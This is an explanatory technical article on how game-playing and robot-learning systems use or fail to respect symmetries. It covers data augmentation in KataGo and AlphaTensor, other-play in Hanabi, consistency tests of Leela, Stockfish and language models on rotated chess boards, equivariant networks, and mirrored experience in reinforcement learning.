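KataGo used far less computing power than AlphaZero. Its main run in Wu's paper used at most 28 graphics cards for 19 days, and Wu estimates that it learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. To see what each of six components contributed, he removed them one at a time, and each removal made training take 1.25 to 1.65 times as long. The symmetries were not among the six, so these experiments do not show how much of KataGo's efficiency comes from them.

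KataGo's published training code uses the symmetries of Go by randomly rotating or reflecting positions as it loads them. It has to transform more of each training record than AlphaGo Zero did, because KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's reply and the final owner of each point. Like the current player's move, these refer to places on the board, so the code rotates or reflects them with the position and leaves only the winner and final score unchanged. During the main run, KataGo generated 241 million training positions and drew 954 million samples from them, about four per position. Four random orientations out of eight include 3.3 different ones on average, so a typical position reached the network in three or four versions.

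When KataGo plays, its network evaluates each new position in a random orientation by default, as AlphaGo Zero's did. A setting lets KataGo average the network's outputs over several orientations at the root of the search, the position where it has to choose a move.

Since version 1.9.0, KataGo has also used symmetry to avoid repeating work. According to its release notes, if the root position is symmetric, the program searches only one move from each set of equivalent moves, then copies the results to the others and rotates the expected continuations to match. On an empty board, this reduces 361 possible first moves to 55. If Black starts on the corner point (16, 16), one diagonal reflection remains, and White's 360 replies reduce to 189. A first move off the diagonals and centre lines removes all the symmetry, so this helps only in the opening. Among equivalent first moves, KataGo picks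 the one in the upper right corner by default.

The same release added an option that makes play less symmetric: KataGo becomes less likely to repeat a corner sequence that it has already played in another corner during the same game. The sequences may be equally good, but the option gives people who practise against the program more variety.

KataGo's public training run began in 2020 and is still going. According to the project's website, the run includes more than 106 million self-play games and switched in August 2026 to transformers, the type of network behind language models. KataGo is far stronger than any human under normal conditions, although researchers have trained opponents that beat it by leading it into unusual positions.

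### Rewriting a problem in AlphaTensor

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, introduced AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that searches for ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. Its symmetries do not come from a board. The school method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, but more additions. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix saves a great deal of work.

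AlphaTensor treats the search as a game for one player. The starting position is a three-dimensional array T, called a tensor, which records which products of entries contribute to which entry of the answer. On each turn the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and subtracts from the array the product u ⊗ v ⊗ w, whose entry at place (i, j, k) is uᵢvⱼwₖ. The game ends when nothing but zeros remains. Each turn costs one point and corresponds to one multiplication, so a win in seven turns on the 2 × 2 problem is a method with seven multiplications:

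T = u₁ ⊗ v₁ ⊗ w₁ + … + u₇ ⊗ v₇ ⊗ w₇

The first symmetry is a *change of basis*, which rewrites the same problem in different coordinates. If we replace every u by Au, every v by Bv and every w by Cw, where A, B and C are invertible matrices, the sum on the right equals a different array, T′, but still has seven terms. Any solution for T′ converts back into a solution for T with the same number of multiplications. At the start of each game, AlphaTensor receives T in a randomly chosen basis and must solve it in that basis. This resembles randomising a simulator more than rotating a stored Go position, because the agent acts in the altered problem.

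Different bases are exactly equivalent in the mathematics, but not in the game AlphaTensor plays. To keep the number of moves finite, the program allows only whole numbers from −2 to 2 in its lists. A change of basis can turn the permitted list (2, 1) into (3, 1), which is not a legal move. A short solution may therefore be available in one basis but not in another. This helps AlphaTensor because it needs to find only one good solution, and using many bases gives it many different chances.

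AlphaTensor also creates training games by reordering moves. Subtraction gives the same result in any order, so the moves of a finished game can be rearranged freely. From each finished game, the program makes one more by swapping a random move with the last. If it swaps the second and seventh moves of a seven-move game, the arrays after moves 2 to 6 all differ from those in the original, giving the network five new intermediate positions to learn from. Unlike rotation, reordering does not match states one to one. It works because the moves do not interfere with one another. In Go, where a stone can capture others, reordering would often produce impossible games.

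For 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, down from the 49 needed when Strassen's method is used twice. It also reduced the count for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 to 96. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. These results don't show how much the symmetries helped, because they come from the whole system, which also learned from artificial problems with known solutions. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon reached 95 for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 by modifying known solutions. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and improve programs, found a method with 48 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

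### Relabelling the colours in Hanabi

Go programs rotate everything in a record together, but in a cooperative game it can be useful to transform only one player's view. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced a training method that does this. The method is meant to improve *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well with a partner the agent has never trained with.

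Agents trained together by self-play can fail to coordinate with agents trained separately, as a game with ten levers shows. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. Each scores 1 if they both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if they both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ. A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1, but another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. Agents taken from two such pairs match with probability 1/9, so their expected score is about 0.11.

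Other-play randomly relabels the equivalent levers for one of the players during training. An agent that favours "lever 3" then finds that its partner's lever 3 may be any of the nine, and it can expect 0.11 from that choice. The tenth lever is the only one that relabelling cannot move, and choosing it earns a dependable 0.9. With J for the expected score of two policies playing together, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

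the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all relabellings φ

where φ(π) is the same policy acting under changed labels. In 30 training runs of the lever game, self-play agents did well with their training partners and badly with new ones, while other-play agents did about equally well with both.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game with five colours and five ranks, is a much harder test. The players try to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints about colour or rank. Hints are limited, and agents learn to pack extra meaning into them. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This works between agents that trained together, but an unfamiliar partner takes the hint as information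 about blue cards and may play the wrong card. Under the usual scoring for AI agents, a team that makes three such errors scores zero.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable under the rules, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. Ordinary data augmentation would relabel the colours in the same way for both players, so a convention about blue would still work because they would agree on which colour was "blue". Other-play gives the two players different labels. A hint that one player means as "blue" may reach the other as "red", so an arbitrary code for a particular colour no longer helps. A convention that treats all colours the same, such as "any colour hint means play your newest card", can still work. So can conventions about ranks, since a 1 and a 5 have different roles in the game and no relabelling exchanges them.

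In the 2020 experiments, agents scored about 24 points with the partners they had trained with, whether or not they used other-play. With independently trained partners, self-play agents averaged only 2.5 points, and other-play raised this to 15.3. The researchers also tried a training task in which agents had to predict facts about their own cards. With new partners, agents averaged 17.7 using this task alone and 22.1 using it with other-play. Arbitrary colour codes were therefore a large part of the problem, but agents could learn to avoid much of it without relabelling.

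Later work has tried to avoid having to know the symmetries in advance. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that discovering symmetries in a new environment is computationally hard. They instead train a hierarchy of agents, each learning to play well with the agent one level below, and get competitive results in Hanabi without specifying any symmetries. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) still uses the 120 colour relabellings but builds them into the agent's network. It also tests whether making existing agents symmetric after training improves them.

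*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) instead learns transformations that leave the expected score nearly unchanged. These include the relabellings, but they can also swap conventions that renaming colours could not turn into each other. With 11 learned transformations, five agents trained by other-play averaged 23.59 points when one player's policy was transformed. When the researchers first applied another of the transformations to the whole agent, the average was about a quarter of a point lower, at 23.34, so the learned symmetries are approximate.

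## Do strong players learn a symmetry that their training did not include?

AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero without training on rotated boards. The match measured how well it played, but not whether it would give a position and its mirror image the same value. A direct test is to compare a program's evaluations of two equivalent positions. If they differ, at least one is wrong, even if nobody plays well enough to know which. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Matching evaluations can still both be wrong, since a program that scored every position as a draw would pass every time.

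### Which chess positions are equivalent

Some chess positions have all the symmetries of the board, although the game as a whole does not. If no pawns are left and neither player can castle, all eight board symmetries are exact, because rotating or reflecting the board does not change how the other pieces move. With pawns on the board, only left-to-right reflection remains exact, because pawns only move forward. It too requires that neither player can castle, since reflection moves a king from its starting square on the e-file to the d-file, where the rules do not allow castling.

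Swapping the colours is an exact symmetry of chess in every position. The tester reflects the board from top to bottom, changes the colour of every piece, switches the side to move and swaps the castling rights. Black then has the prospects that White had, since chess has no komi. An evaluation from the viewpoint of the player to move should stay the same, while one from White's viewpoint should change sign.

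### Leela Chess Zero on rotated boards

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that grew out of efforts to reproduce AlphaZero. They generated 200,000 random positions without pawns or castling rights, in which both sides had the same four pieces. They applied seven board symmetries to each position and recorded the largest difference in Leela's evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leela's tree search evaluated 400 positions (nodes) per board, enough for superhuman play.

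The evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, by more than 0.1 in 6.1%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Leela had therefore learned a fair approximation of the symmetry, since in about four out of five positions no rotation or reflection changed the score by more than 0.05. The test is strict because it takes the largest difference from several comparisons. But a difference of 0.5 equals the gap between a draw and a position halfway to a certain win.

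Fluri and colleagues also searched for these severe failures with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random boards, favoured those whose Leela scores changed most after a half turn, and recombined and altered them for up to 20 generations. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, its scores differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm produced.

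Increasing the search from 400 to 1,600 nodes lowered the share of random positions with a difference above 0.05 only from 20.2% to 15.0%. Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of search more closely with another check, in which they played Leela's recommended move and tested whether Leela's evaluation stayed nearly the same. With a single node, which means no real search, the evaluation shifted by more than 0.05 in 53.9% of positions. The figure was 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. Going from 400 to 3,200 nodes thus cut these failures by a factor of three, and larger failures by a factor of up to 6.6.

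The single-node figure suggests that the network alone is much less consistent than the whole program. The rotation figures all come from the network and the search together, so they probably overstate how well the network itself has learned the symmetry.

### Why swapping the colours causes fewer failures

Fluri and colleagues also swapped the colours in 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of them, a fiftieth of the rate for rotations and reflections.

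The main reason is probably the form of Leela's input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) explains that Leela turns the board to keep the current player's side in the same place, so the network does not have to learn the symmetry between White and Black. This is canonicalisation, much like AlphaGo Zero's treatment of black and white stones. It isn't quite complete, because one of the 112 input grids described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) marks which side is to move. A network can therefore still respond to colour, which may account for some of the remaining 0.4%.

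The two tests also used different kinds of position, which could explain at most part of the gap. A network may well be steadier on master games than on randomly scattered pieces. But Fluri and colleagues took positions from the same database in which a player had only one legal move, and the evaluations before and after that move differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of cases.

Leela could treat rotated boards in the same way as swapped colours. A version from May 2020 added an optional input format "allowing board flips and rotations", according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). The aim was to stop trivially equivalent positions from reaching the network as different inputs, according to a release note quoted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*. Fluri and colleagues tested a later network, T807785. Its number places it in the T80 run, which began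 in April 2022 according to Leela Chess Zero's list of training runs. It almost certainly did not use the option for pawnless boards, because identical inputs would have produced nearly identical evaluations. Whether any of Leela's later main networks use it is unclear.

### Stockfish and the order of moves

Stockfish, the other leading open-source chess program, instead looks ahead a chosen number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and skips lines that cannot affect its choice given what it has already found. In *Metamorphic testing of chess engines*, Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations under every transformation they tried.

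The original study had stopped the search at 10 plies. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, considered this far too shallow, and the four titled players they interviewed agreed. Martin and colleagues reproduced the original results and then searched to 15 and 20 plies. To their surprise, the deeper search did not reduce failures on the original positions, which included random boards and checkmate puzzles. Failures under the colour swap became more common.

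By contrast, reflecting the board produced almost no failures in 21,000 positions from real games, searched to 20 plies, once Martin and colleagues allowed a difference of 30 centipawns (0.3 pawns). They also ran Stockfish on 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each. In every case the discrepancies stopped beyond some depth, though they could disappear and return before then. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead at 20 plies. After a colour swap it should have put Black ahead by the same amount, but it gave Black a lead of 2.17 pawns. The two evaluations converged after about 25 plies.

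Martin and colleagues traced many of the discrepancies to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves, which changes when the board is reflected. The program compares later moves with the first ones it examines, so a different order leads it to skip different lines and sometimes to reach a different score. To test this, they made the program list the moves of a position and its mirror image in matching order. At a search depth of 10 plies, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and 64% of those on real ones. At 20 plies, it removed only 10% on random positions and 5% on real ones, although about half of the differences became small.

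Martin and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a feature of the search and that removing it would slow the program without making it stronger, but Fluri and colleagues treat every inconsistency as evidence of an error. The two views are compatible because, if two equivalent positions receive different scores, one score must be wrong, but a search that stops early can produce a wrong score without any fault in the code. A failed symmetry test therefore does not by itself show a gap in what a network has learned.

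Fluri and colleagues adjusted how much two versions of Stockfish searched until each played about as well as Leela. One version evaluates positions with a neural network, the other with a formula written by human experts. The first three programs in the table are therefore about equally strong. The fourth is weaker because it uses the human-written formula with much less search.

| Program | Search nodes | Rotations and reflections: differences above 0.05 | Colour swap: differences above 0.05 |
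|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 400 | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| Stockfish, neural network | 81,000 | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Stockfish, human formula | 4.1 million | 3.7% | 16.4% |
| Stockfish, human formula | 81,000 | 25.9% | 25.8% |

Stockfish rates a very likely win as a certain one, which exaggerates differences in its scores, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Leela's. The pattern within each row is more reliable. Leela was far steadier under colour swaps than under rotations, while the opposite was true of the equally strong versions of Stockfish. Programs of equal strength evidently need not follow a given symmetry equally well. In the last two rows, searching about 50 times as many nodes with the same formula cut failures under rotation and reflection from 25.9% to 3.7%. These studies covered Stockfish 15, 15.1 and 16, and version 18 has since introduced a new network design.

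### Language models and rotated text

A language model usually receives a chess position as a line of text that lists the pieces rank by rank, starting from Black's side. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six models 500 pairs of pawnless positions in this notation, each pair a board and the same board rotated by 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the model's scores for the two boards were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Even by this loose standard, the best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent on only 10.6% of pairs, and the worst, DeepSeek Chat, on 1.6%.

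Those percentages include refusals to answer as failures, which hides large differences between the models. Grok left at least one position unanswered in 387 pairs. It gave ordinary scores to both positions in 104 pairs, and the two scores agreed in 53 of those. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both positions in 366 pairs, but the scores agreed in only 14. Some other models often reported a forced checkmate where Stockfish found none.

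Many failures began with misreading the board. The six models together declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, and nearly always described the rotated position as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the usual form of the text, which rotation changes by putting white pieces where black ones usually stand. Left-to-right reflection keeps the ranks in their usual order, and the models performed much better on it, with GPT-5.1 consistent on 73.2% of reflected pairs.

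Not all of the rotated pairs were exactly equivalent. In 223 of them, the original position still allowed castling, which the rotation removed. These pairs were at least close to equivalent, because Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other. The castling difference cannot explain the result, because even if all 53 of Grok's consistent pairs were among the 277 unaffected ones, Grok would have been consistent on only 19% of those. The positions were also odd, since Hu and colleagues made them by playing random moves and then deleting every pawn, but the models handled the same positions much better before rotation.

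None of the six models evaluated chess positions well. Their scores differed from Stockfish's by 330 to 736 centipawns on average, and five of them answered without reasoning first. The results are therefore better evidence of how models read an unfamiliar text than of what a strong player learns. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, but there seem to be no comparable rotation tests of the newer models.

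### What strength requires of a player

A program that evaluated every position correctly would respect every symmetry. Strong play requires only good evaluations, after search, of the positions that arise in the program's games. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so a chess program can misjudge some of their rotations and still play almost as well. Go may require a network to learn more of the symmetry, because similar shapes occur in all four corners and a program needs to handle each of them. AlphaZero's results are compatible with a well-learned symmetry, but also with errors that its search mostly corrected.

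None of these studies compared otherwise matching programs trained with and without transformed copies, so they cannot show how much augmentation would improve consistency. Ttl (2019), a Leela developer, tried something close to this in *Randomly flip training positions*, proposing code that randomly reflected training positions and their move probabilities whenever castling was impossible. Early games suggested that the resulting network was weaker, but Ttl compared playing strength rather than consistency. Measuring the effect on consistency would require training two networks on the same games, one with random reflections and rotations where these are exact symmetries, and comparing their evaluations before any search.

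## Should a symmetry go into the data or into the network?

Training a network on rotated boards makes it treat them roughly alike. A designer who wants exact agreement can build the symmetry into the program instead, though this takes more computing or design work. The choice is harder for a robot, because its symmetries are rarely perfect and a program that enforces a false one will make systematic mistakes. Few experiments compare the methods directly, so much of the evidence shows only that using a symmetry works better than ignoring it.

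### Five routes compared

The table uses the eight symmetries of a Go board as its example.

| Route | Exact? | Main cost | If the symmetry is slightly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | No | More examples to learn | The designer can add fewer copies |
| Mirror loss | No | Extra passes during training, and a weight to tune | The designer can lower the weight |
| Averaging over transformed inputs | Yes | Eight passes for every decision | Wrong answers enter the average |
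| Canonicalisation | Yes, for values | Finding the standard orientation | The network cannot tell the versions apart |
| Equivariant layers | Yes | Special layers for each symmetry | The network cannot represent the difference |

Canonicalisation is exact for values but not always for moves. An empty board looks the same in all eight orientations, so there is no unique way to map the chosen move back to the original board, and the program may always open in the same corner.

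A false symmetry can cause the same error whether it goes into the data or into the network. Suppose a robot has a weak right leg, so that some step is worth 10 and its mirror image only 8. If the robot encounters both equally often and the program adds a mirrored copy of every example, each step has as many targets of 10 as of 8. The best estimate for both is then 9, which is also what a symmetric network would learn. The advantage of augmentation is that the designer can mirror only some of the data, or stop mirroring late in training, so that the real examples move the two estimates toward their true values.

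Complete augmentation, which trains on every transformed copy of the data, can also produce an exact symmetry, though only in the average output of many networks. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that when infinitely many infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and train this way, their average output is exactly equivariant throughout training, even on inputs unlike the training data.

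The reason is easiest to see with a rotation. For each random starting network, there is an equally likely twin with its first-layer weights rotated. If the training data contain every rotation, then throughout training the twin gives each position the value that the first network gives the rotated position. Averaging over all starting networks therefore gives both positions the same value. A single network isn't averaged with its twin, so its values for the two positions can still differ, and a small ensemble is only approximately symmetric.

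### Tying the weights of a filter

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the board. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the results. For example, a 2 × 2 filter might have the weights 1 and 3 in its top row and 2 and 4 in its bottom row. A single stone under the top left weight gives an output of 1. In the mirror image, the stone is under the top right weight and the output is 3.

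The two weights in each row must be equal for the outputs to match on every pattern of stones. *Weight tying* enforces this by storing one number for both. If the program averages the weights within each row, the filter becomes 2, 2 over 3, 3, and the stone gives an output of 2 on either side. The top-to-bottom mirror then requires the two rows to match, which leaves one free weight out of four. A 3 × 3 filter keeps three free weights, one for the centre, one for the sides and one for the corners.

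In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey used this method in a network that predicted the moves of professional players. They considered training on all eight versions of each position but rejected the idea as too slow. Training their final network for ten passes through the data took four days, so eight times as much data would have taken about a month.

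To measure the effect of tying, they trained a smaller five-layer network with and without it. Removing it reduced accuracy from 36.77% to 34.95%, the largest loss from removing any single feature they tested. The average rank of the professional's move in the network's list also worsened, from 7.50 to 8.32. But the untied network trained on positions only in their original orientation, so this comparison doesn't show whether tying is better than augmentation. The estimate of a month assumes ten passes through all eight versions. Maddison and colleagues avoided that extra training time in the same year by picking one random orientation each time a position came up.

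Symmetry reduces the number of independent weights in a filter by less than a factor of eight because some weights lie on mirror lines, as some cells do in the nine-cell grid. A 5 × 5 filter has six independent weights instead of 25, about a fourfold reduction. The reduction is nearly eightfold in the network's last layer, which connects every point of the board to every other and holds most of the weights.

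A fully symmetric filter also can't distinguish a horizontal row of stones from a vertical one, so later layers have to recover the direction from other information. Blair's *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, submitted to a journal in 2009 but not accepted, had already addressed this by using some units that change sign when the board turns. For example, a filter can have weights of +1 to the left and right of a point and −1 above and below it. Stones to the left and right of the point give +2, and after a quarter turn they give −2. The network still respects the rotation because the weights in the next layer account for the change of sign.

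Blair's network had 2,310 connections at each point of the board but only 714 free weights. It learned from 860,000 games of self-play on a 9 × 9 board, which took about five days on a desktop computer. Its play improved unevenly during training.

### Moves that have a direction

In Go, a move is a point on the board, so reflecting the network's output grid reflects the move. Chess needs another step because AlphaZero's network has a separate output grid for each direction and distance, and the position in the grid gives the piece's starting square. For example, the mirror image of a rook moving three squares right from a1 is a rook moving three squares left from h1. Reflecting the output grid transfers the entry from a1 to h1 but leaves it in the grid for moves to the right, which would take the rook off the board. The program therefore also has to swap the grids for left and right.

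Carroll and Beel (2020), in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games*, describe a construction that can handle such outputs and works with any type of layer. For a mirror symmetry g, the network carries two sets of signals, X₁ and X₂, which both start as copies of the board. An ordinary layer f becomes

f′(X₁, X₂) = ( f(X₁, X₂), g·f(g·X₂, g·X₁) )

The layer runs once on the unchanged signals and once on the mirrored signals in swapped order, and the program mirrors the second result back. Mirroring the input board swaps the two outputs and mirrors each one. The last step adds them, so their order doesn't matter and the final output is the mirror image of the original output. For chess, g has to swap the left and right grids as well as reflect each one.

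Each layer runs twice, but Carroll and Beel halve the number of features in most layers to keep the network the same size. Across a wide range of sizes, their networks played checkers better and overfitted less than equivalent networks without the built-in symmetry.

Designers can also let a computer find the permitted weights. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), by van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, does this by averaging random weights over the symmetries, and it transforms states and actions together, as the theory of homomorphisms requires. Suppose a cart balances a pole by pushing right or left, and a layer multiplies the pole's tilt to the right by 0.8 to score "push right" and by 0.2 to score "push left". Mirroring reverses the tilt and swaps the two actions, which turns these weights into −0.2 and −0.8. Averaging the two versions gives 0.3 and −0.3. A tilt of 10 degrees to the right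 then scores 3 for pushing right and −3 for pushing left, and the same tilt to the left reverses the scores.

Repeating this with many random starting weights gives all the independent patterns that respect the symmetry, and training then adjusts only how much of each to use. Van der Pol and colleagues found that their networks learned to balance a pole, cross a grid and play Pong faster than unstructured ones.

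### Turning every Gomoku board the same way

Gomoku, in which players try to place five stones in a row, has the same eight board symmetries as Go. *Switchable Lightweight Anti-Symmetric Processing (SLAP) with CNN Outspeeds Data Augmentation* (Suen and Alonso, 2023) compares augmentation with canonicalisation on an 8 × 8 board. The SLAP program writes out all eight versions of a position as lists of numbers and keeps the largest list. On a 2 × 2 board with one stone, the possible lists are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. SLAP always picks 1000, so the network receives a board with the stone in the top left corner, wherever it was originally. SLAP records which transformation it used and reverses it to map the network's move probabilities back to the original board.

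In the first test, which did not use self-play, Suen and Alonso generated artificial positions, some with a winning move available, and trained networks to recognise the wins. SLAP used 10,064 training positions, and augmentation used all 80,512 transformed versions. The best networks of both kinds reached almost the same error, but SLAP got there 83.2% faster on average, measured in training steps. This is probably because the SLAP network was trained on each of its positions eight times as often in a given number of steps.

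SLAP did worse when data were scarce. It failed to converge with 2,516 positions or fewer, while training on the eight times as many produced by augmentation still succeeded. The augmented copies were evidently not redundant.

SLAP's advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning. Across 5,000 games of self-play, the best SLAP program won 26 of 30 test games and the best augmented program won 28, too small a difference to show which was better. The augmented program first reached 26 wins after 1,250 training games, while the SLAP program needed 3,000. Suen and Alonso point out that training the network took only 1% to 2% of the computing time, so learning faster from each batch could save little time. Playing games took most of the time, and SLAP took about 11% longer per move. They also suspect that SLAP needed different training settings.

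Canonicalisation has a further drawback in a game. SLAP first compares the stones of the player whose turn it is, so the standard orientation can change from one turn to the next. Two positions that differ by a single stone may therefore reach the network in different orientations.

### Mirrored experience in a robot's memory

Many robot-learning methods store transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. *Off-policy* methods can learn from actions chosen by an older policy or by something else, so they suit mirrored experience well. A Q-learning target needs only the reward and the next state, so the robot need not have chosen the mirrored action, provided that the mirrored transition is valid.

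In *Invariant Transform Experience Replay* (2020), Lin, Huang and colleagues reflected whole simulated attempts at reaching, sliding and lifting objects, including the goal, and stored up to 15 reflected versions. According to *SymmGrid* (Everett, Gunter and colleagues, 2026), this made learning 3 to 13 times as efficient as it was with hindsight experience replay, a standard method that relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal the robot did reach.

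Corrado and Hanna found that new states and actions often matter more than extra rewards. They also found that an agent should not reuse the same augmented copies too often. Learning improved substantially when they generated more copies but kept the copies' share of each training batch the same, and the agent could solve some tasks only this way.

Everett and colleagues used far more copies, on a real robot arm, and shifted experience sideways instead of reflecting it. If the arm, the peg it holds and the board with the hole all move 5 cm to the left, the arm should make the same movements as before, and a camera on its wrist sees the same picture. Only the recorded positions change, so the program can store many copies without duplicating the images. It makes 729 versions of every step, in a 27 × 27 grid spread over a 30 cm square.

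The baseline was SERL, a software suite that trains robots directly on hardware and already uses DrQ's image shifts. Inserting a peg took 18.5 minutes of training on average, compared with 26 for SERL. In a cable-routing task, the arm reached SERL's best training success rate of 78.9% in 11 minutes, compared with 23.9 for SERL. Each figure averages five training runs, a large number for experiments on a physical robot.

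A third task, moving a soft ball between trays, used a fixed camera as well as one on the wrist. Shifting the scene changes the fixed camera's picture, so the program has to warp it. The warp treats everything as lying on one flat surface, but the ball, the trays and the arm are at different heights, so they end up slightly out of place. Everett and colleagues got the best results with a grid of only 3 × 3 over a smaller area. With this setup, the arm reached 92% success in 94.6 minutes, compared with 130 minutes for SERL.

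They also point out that copies push real experience out of the buffer. The buffer in the first two tasks held 3.6 million entries. At 729 entries per step, it had room for only about 4,900 real steps, but the ball task ran for 10,000.

Building rotational symmetry into the network also works well for robots. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Wang, Walters and Platt, is named after the group of all rotations in a plane. When a camera looks straight down at a table, rotating the scene rotates both the image and the best hand movement. Everett and colleagues credit this method with roughly a tenfold gain in sample efficiency. A follow-up on a real robot arm combined a network that had the eight board symmetries built in with data augmentation, adding four randomly rotated copies of each training example to cover the angles in between. Training took between 45 minutes and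 2 hours 40 minutes, depending on the task.

### Why mirrored actions trouble PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method for training walking robots in simulation, is *on-policy*: it learns from actions that the current policy has just chosen, then discards them. For each action it uses the ratio

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which starts at 1 and changes as the policy does. PPO multiplies ρ by the advantage, A, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average. It maximises

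min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds the ratio within a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. This normally removes the incentive to change the policy far in one update.

The policy did not choose the mirrored action. Suppose a robot's policy favours its left leg. In some state it steps with the left leg with probability 0.5, but in the mirrored state it steps with the right leg with probability only 0.05. If the program divides by the probability of the original action, the mirrored step starts with a ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. A good mirrored step then has a tenth of its proper influence, and clipping removes the influence of a bad one entirely.

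The reverse case is worse because the mirror image of a rare right-leg step is a common left-leg step, and its ratio starts at 0.5/0.05 = 10. If the advantage is negative, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the mirrored example's gradient has ten times the weight of a real one's.

Dividing by the old policy's probability for the mirrored action makes every ratio start at 1, but the data then contains mirrored steps more or less often than the policy would choose them. The advantage estimates are also unreliable because they are based on what the robot's asymmetric policy did next. A similar mismatch arises when PPO trains on altered images.

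None of this matters if the policy is symmetric, since both probabilities are then equal. Mittal, Rudin and colleagues (2024) built on this in *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies*. A new policy can start out nearly symmetric, and it should stay that way if every update contains both versions of each step. The team compared mirrored data with a mirror loss on tasks that included a four-legged robot climbing boxes, and found that mirrored data led to faster learning and better behaviour.

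Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex*, chose the mirror loss for PPO. It avoids the ratio altogether, because it asks only whether the policy is consistent. For a mirrored state gs, the program adds two penalties:

‖π(gs) − g·π(s)‖² and (V(gs) − V(s))²

The first penalty compares actions and the second compares values. After training, the average score of a simulated two-legged walker rose from 2,724 with ordinary PPO to 3,672, and that of a four-legged "ant" rose from 2,809 to 3,729. Removing the penalty on values hurt performance the most, which suggests that earlier methods gave up some performance by mirroring only the policy.

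Zhen and colleagues got their best results when they set the penalty's weight to 0.1 and gradually reduced it to zero during training. A weight of 0.25 or more made learning unstable.

For soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, Zhen and colleagues average two learning targets instead. Suppose a step earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic values the next state at 5 but its mirror image at 6. The two targets are then 5.5 and 6.4, and the program trains both the original step and its mirror image towards their average, 5.95. Scores rose on all six tasks, but only slightly where ordinary SAC was already near the maximum. The other augmentations tested added random noise to the robot's readings or rescaled them. Neither is a symmetry of the task, so the results don't show whether Reflex is better than plain mirrored copies.

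### A symmetric encoder with augmented data

Using mirrored data takes a lot of computation when a robot has a camera and a memory, because the program has to process every mirrored image and recompute the memory the robot would have formed from mirrored images. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for a humanoid that walks over stairs, gaps and platforms. An equivariant encoder compresses the depth image and recent body readings into a short code whose entries come in left and right pairs. Swapping the pairs gives exactly the code that the mirrored input would have produced, so the program encodes each input once, mirrors the code, and adds the mirrored steps to PPO's training data.

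Compared with mirroring the raw inputs, this approach cut peak graphics memory from 28.8 to 23.7 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer card. It also earned higher returns in the same training time. Without any symmetry method, the humanoid drifted when turning on the spot and always led with the same leg.

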